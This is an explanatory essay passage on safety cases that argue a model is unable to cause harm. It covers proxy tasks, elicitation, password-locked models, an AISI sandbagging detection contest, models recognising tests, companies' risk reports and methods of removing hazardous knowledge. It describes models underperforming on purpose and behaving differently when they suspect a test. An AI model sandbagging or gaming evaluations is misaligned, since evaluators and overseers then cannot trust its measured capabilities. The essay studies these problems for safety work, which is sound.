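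The bound applies only to the tested task. A high score can overstate what a model could do in practice, for instance if it has memorised the answers.

### The inability argument, premise by premise

Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out the argument in general form, and Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked it out for cyberattacks. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

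1. The developer has identified the ways in which the model could cause unacceptable harm.
2. A model that fails certain safe test tasks, called proxy tasks, could not cause harm in any of those ways.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks.
4. The elicitation was strong enough to bring out any relevant ability the model has.
5. No later tool, technique or training will close the gap while the model is in use.

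It follows that the model can't cause unacceptable harm, even without safeguards.

One of Goemans and colleagues' examples is an attack on critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The model could make someone with no technical background as effective at this as a cybersecurity apprentice. Testers can't let it attack a real grid, so they use practice systems where the goal is to find a hidden string of text. If the model's help doesn't bring a novice up to an apprentice's level on these systems, the developer infers that it wouldn't on a real grid either.

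The list of harms may be incomplete, and the safety argument for the runway network had the same weakness. Goemans and colleagues shorten the work by testing the easiest attacks, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This reasoning is sound for attacks that resemble known ones. For new kinds of attack, they rely on monitoring after release, but they admit that the damage could happen too fast for anyone to respond and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" against each system, so that regulators hear both sides.

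The main objection to the proxy tasks is that a model might fail them and still be able to do the dangerous task. For example, Clymer and colleagues suggest opening an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, as a proxy for surviving and making money on the internet. A model might fail only because it couldn't work out the site's registration page, and still be able to earn money elsewhere. A proxy task supports the argument only if it is no harder than the dangerous task. Goemans and colleagues add that evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks at which the model does badly, and that scoring skills separately can miss what a model can do by combining them. It's also hard to measure what a novice or an apprentice can do, because volunteers in a study may be less determined than real attackers.

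Testers may also fail to bring out an ability that the model has. Under Goemans and colleagues' most demanding standard, testers improve the prompts, add tools and fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task) until more effort gains little. Even then, a foreign government might have better training material, such as a private collection of security flaws. Fine-tuning can also fail when the examples demonstrate one method but the model could succeed only by another. And a sufficiently capable model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

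The premise that future techniques won't give the model the ability is a forecast, and past forecasts of this kind would often have been wrong. Simply getting models to reason step by step before answering made them substantially better at many tasks. When such a technique appears, a company can repeat its tests. If it then needs to withdraw the model, it can do so only if it has kept the weights private, because it can't recall published copies.

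Clymer and colleagues' remedy is a margin of safety, meaning that the model also fails much easier versions of the dangerous task. They thought GPT-2, a model from 2019, was unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever anyone did with it. But the margin shrinks as models improve. They rated the argument "strong" for weak systems but "weak" in how well it scales, because a model that could automate half of all mental work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

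### How much further training recovers

To test the premise about elicitation, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with about seven billion weights to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

Fine-tuning worked very well with good examples. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because the model learns less from a single letter than from a page of working. Demonstrations of one skill could also unlock others, including some locked behind a different password.

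Demonstrations from a weaker model worked less well. The locked model surpassed the weaker model but never reached its own hidden level, however many demonstrations it got. When the researchers could only grade answers, they used reinforcement learning, which makes good attempts more frequent by rewarding them. This often recovered most of the performance too, if the model's first attempts were good enough.

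These results support inability arguments when experts can demonstrate the task. They are much less reassuring about a model that might be better at the task than any expert, because nobody could write the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning would help only if the model sometimes succeeded and the testers could recognise a success. The experiments also date from 2024 and used models far weaker than those of late 2026.

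### Detecting deliberate underperformance

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, held a contest to see whether investigators could spot sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed unless a trigger was present, and another team had to work out which ones. By AISI's count, the contest included ten detection methods.

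A model counted as a sandbagger only if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher with its password on at least one test and the difference was statistically significant over 100 questions. The significance calculation uses only the questions where the password changed the result. Suppose the model gets 10 questions right only with the password and none right only without it. Chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 500 tries, because 2 × (1/2)^10 is about 0.002. If the split is 20 to 10, the gap is still 10 points, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten, so the model would not qualify.

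The other models were honest decoys, and the first team could design them to look suspicious. This improved on earlier contests, where investigators lost nothing by suspecting every model.

The investigators could not reliably tell the sandbaggers from the decoys. Methods that relied only on a model's answers could fail if a sandbagger convincingly imitated a weaker model. Further training recovered the sandbaggers' full performance with only one correct demonstration of the task, but it sometimes improved the decoys too, so a rising score was poor evidence that a model had been sandbagging.

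That confusion does little harm to an inability argument, because the developer needs to know whether the model can do the dangerous task after training, not whether its earlier low score came from deceit or a bad prompt. The sandbagging models were also artificial, since the first team had trained them to underperform. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but had no evidence that any did so spontaneously.

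### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often recognise when they are being tested, which they must do before they can behave differently in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of the cases tested, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to cheema, such awareness affected a choice in 43% of transcripts in Anthropic's own audits, as mentioned earlier, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

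This makes a failed test less informative. Let h be the chance, before the test, that the model has a dangerous ability. Let m be the chance that a model with the ability would fail anyway, either because the elicitation was weak or because it underperformed on purpose. If a model without the ability always fails, then after a failure

P(has the ability) = hm / (hm + 1 − h)

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and it fails a test that only a model with the ability could pass. If a model with the ability would fail the test 5% of the time, the failure reduces the chance that this model has it to about 1.2%. If such a model would fail half the time, the chance only falls to about 11%, and if it would always fail, the chance stays at 20%. Repeating the test doesn't help if the model would fail for the same reason every time.

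Awareness alone doesn't determine m, because a model can suspect it is being tested and still do its best. AISI's 96% figure also comes from tests of behaviour, and models may be less suspicious of an ordinary programming exercise.

Test awareness probably weakens evidence about a model's intentions more than evidence about its abilities. Good behaviour in a test proves little if the model can detect the test, as Volkswagen's cars could detect emissions tests. To check for a hidden ability, testers can at least fine-tune the model on the task and see whether its score rises. They have no equivalent check for intentions, since training a model to behave well in a test only makes it more likely to pass that test. This is a good reason to prefer safety arguments based on inability, for as long as the model lacks the ability.

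### How companies have used the argument

Goemans and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers relied largely on inability arguments, explicitly or implicitly. Anthropic's policy, for example, required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had been able to rule out this ability in earlier models, but it could not make the same inability argument for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. It had not established that Opus 4 had the ability, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution. They included stricter filters on weapons-related requests and better protection against theft of the weights. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological risks in July 2025 with its ChatGPT agent.

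Both companies thereby put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was safe. This seems right, because a test score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. A developer would benefit from weak elicitation if it could wait for definite proof of danger.

By late 2026, evidence in some areas suggested that models had dangerous abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company has very strong biological safeguards because of "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people with biological tasks. In cybersecurity, X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August after internal tests showed significant progress that took the model past the company's "critical" threshold. Mowshowitz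 reports in *AI #181* that OpenAI still planned a wide release. A developer in this position has to argue that its safeguards will hold, which Clymer and colleagues call a control argument.

Arguments about models that might act against their developers still rely heavily on what the models cannot do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its case with the claim that the company's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. The company lists several ways it could be wrong. The models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, these capabilities might grow suddenly as models get larger, and models might be aware of being tested more often than it thinks.

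METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities rather than the quality of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

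If METR is right, the reassurance will stop being valid as models improve, and METR's own tests suggest that it may be hard to tell when. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. The model solved some tasks that no earlier public model had solved. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of the general trend and partly because of a little extra information from Anthropic.

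To assess Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from the developer, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran only a few tests of its own over ten working days. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. To set an upper limit on a model's abilities, a tester needs tasks that the model fails, and each new model fails fewer of them. The alternative is to rely more on information from the developer, which has an interest in the result.

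Outsiders have disagreed with Anthropic about where the limit lies. In May, METR wrote that Anthropic's February argument about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic was expected to revise its report. METR had much fuller access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

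### Removing the ability

One way to try to ensure that a model lacks a dangerous ability is to remove the relevant documents before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. They tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on such text. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as existing methods applied after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities from the filtering.

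Filtering also makes the argument for inability depend less on elicitation, because testers can't elicit knowledge the model never acquired. But a filter may miss some documents, and a capable model might use general science to work out some of what was removed. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could use the dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. A model shown to lack a dangerous ability on its own may therefore have it once given access to the web.

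Unlearning takes less computation because it works on a finished model. The developer trains the model to do badly on the dangerous subject while preserving its other answers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called RMU, which reduced one model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from about 64% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only about one percentage point.

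The models seem to have kept most of the knowledge. Later that year, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the hazardous ability by fine-tuning RMU models on ten unrelated examples. Deeb and Roger devised a stricter test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning should have removed, then tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first ones. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy, so the other facts must still have been in the weights.

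A developer can also try to confine the knowledge to one part of the model during training and then delete that part. Normally, each training example can adjust all the weights. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, from December 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues let examples labelled as biology adjust only a reserved set of weights. Biology that the labels missed also tended to collect there, which helps with the main practical problem of filtering. After they deleted the reserved weights, restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as after RMU. They tested this on small models, including one trained on English Wikipedia.

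| Method | Retraining that brings the ability back | Useful ability lost |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Models still resisted after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens | None seen in unrelated subjects, but legitimate knowledge of the filtered subject goes too |
| Unlearning with RMU | Ten unrelated examples recovered most of it | About one point on a test of general knowledge |
| Confining and deleting | Seven times as many steps as after RMU | The whole labelled subject, which was all of biology in the Wikipedia test |

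The researchers used different models, subjects and measures of recovery, so the rows are not directly comparable. Still, unlearning looks too weak to support a claim that a model lacks an ability if attackers can retrain it. It may be enough if the company keeps the weights private and users can only send prompts, although it then works more like a safeguard than an absence of the ability. With confinement, a company could keep the reserved part for approved laboratories and give everyone else the version without it.

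All three methods suit dangers that depend on a fairly separate body of knowledge, such as how to make a particular virus more infectious. They are much harder to apply to hacking, because a model learns to attack software largely by learning how software works and fails, and it needs the same knowledge to repair security flaws.
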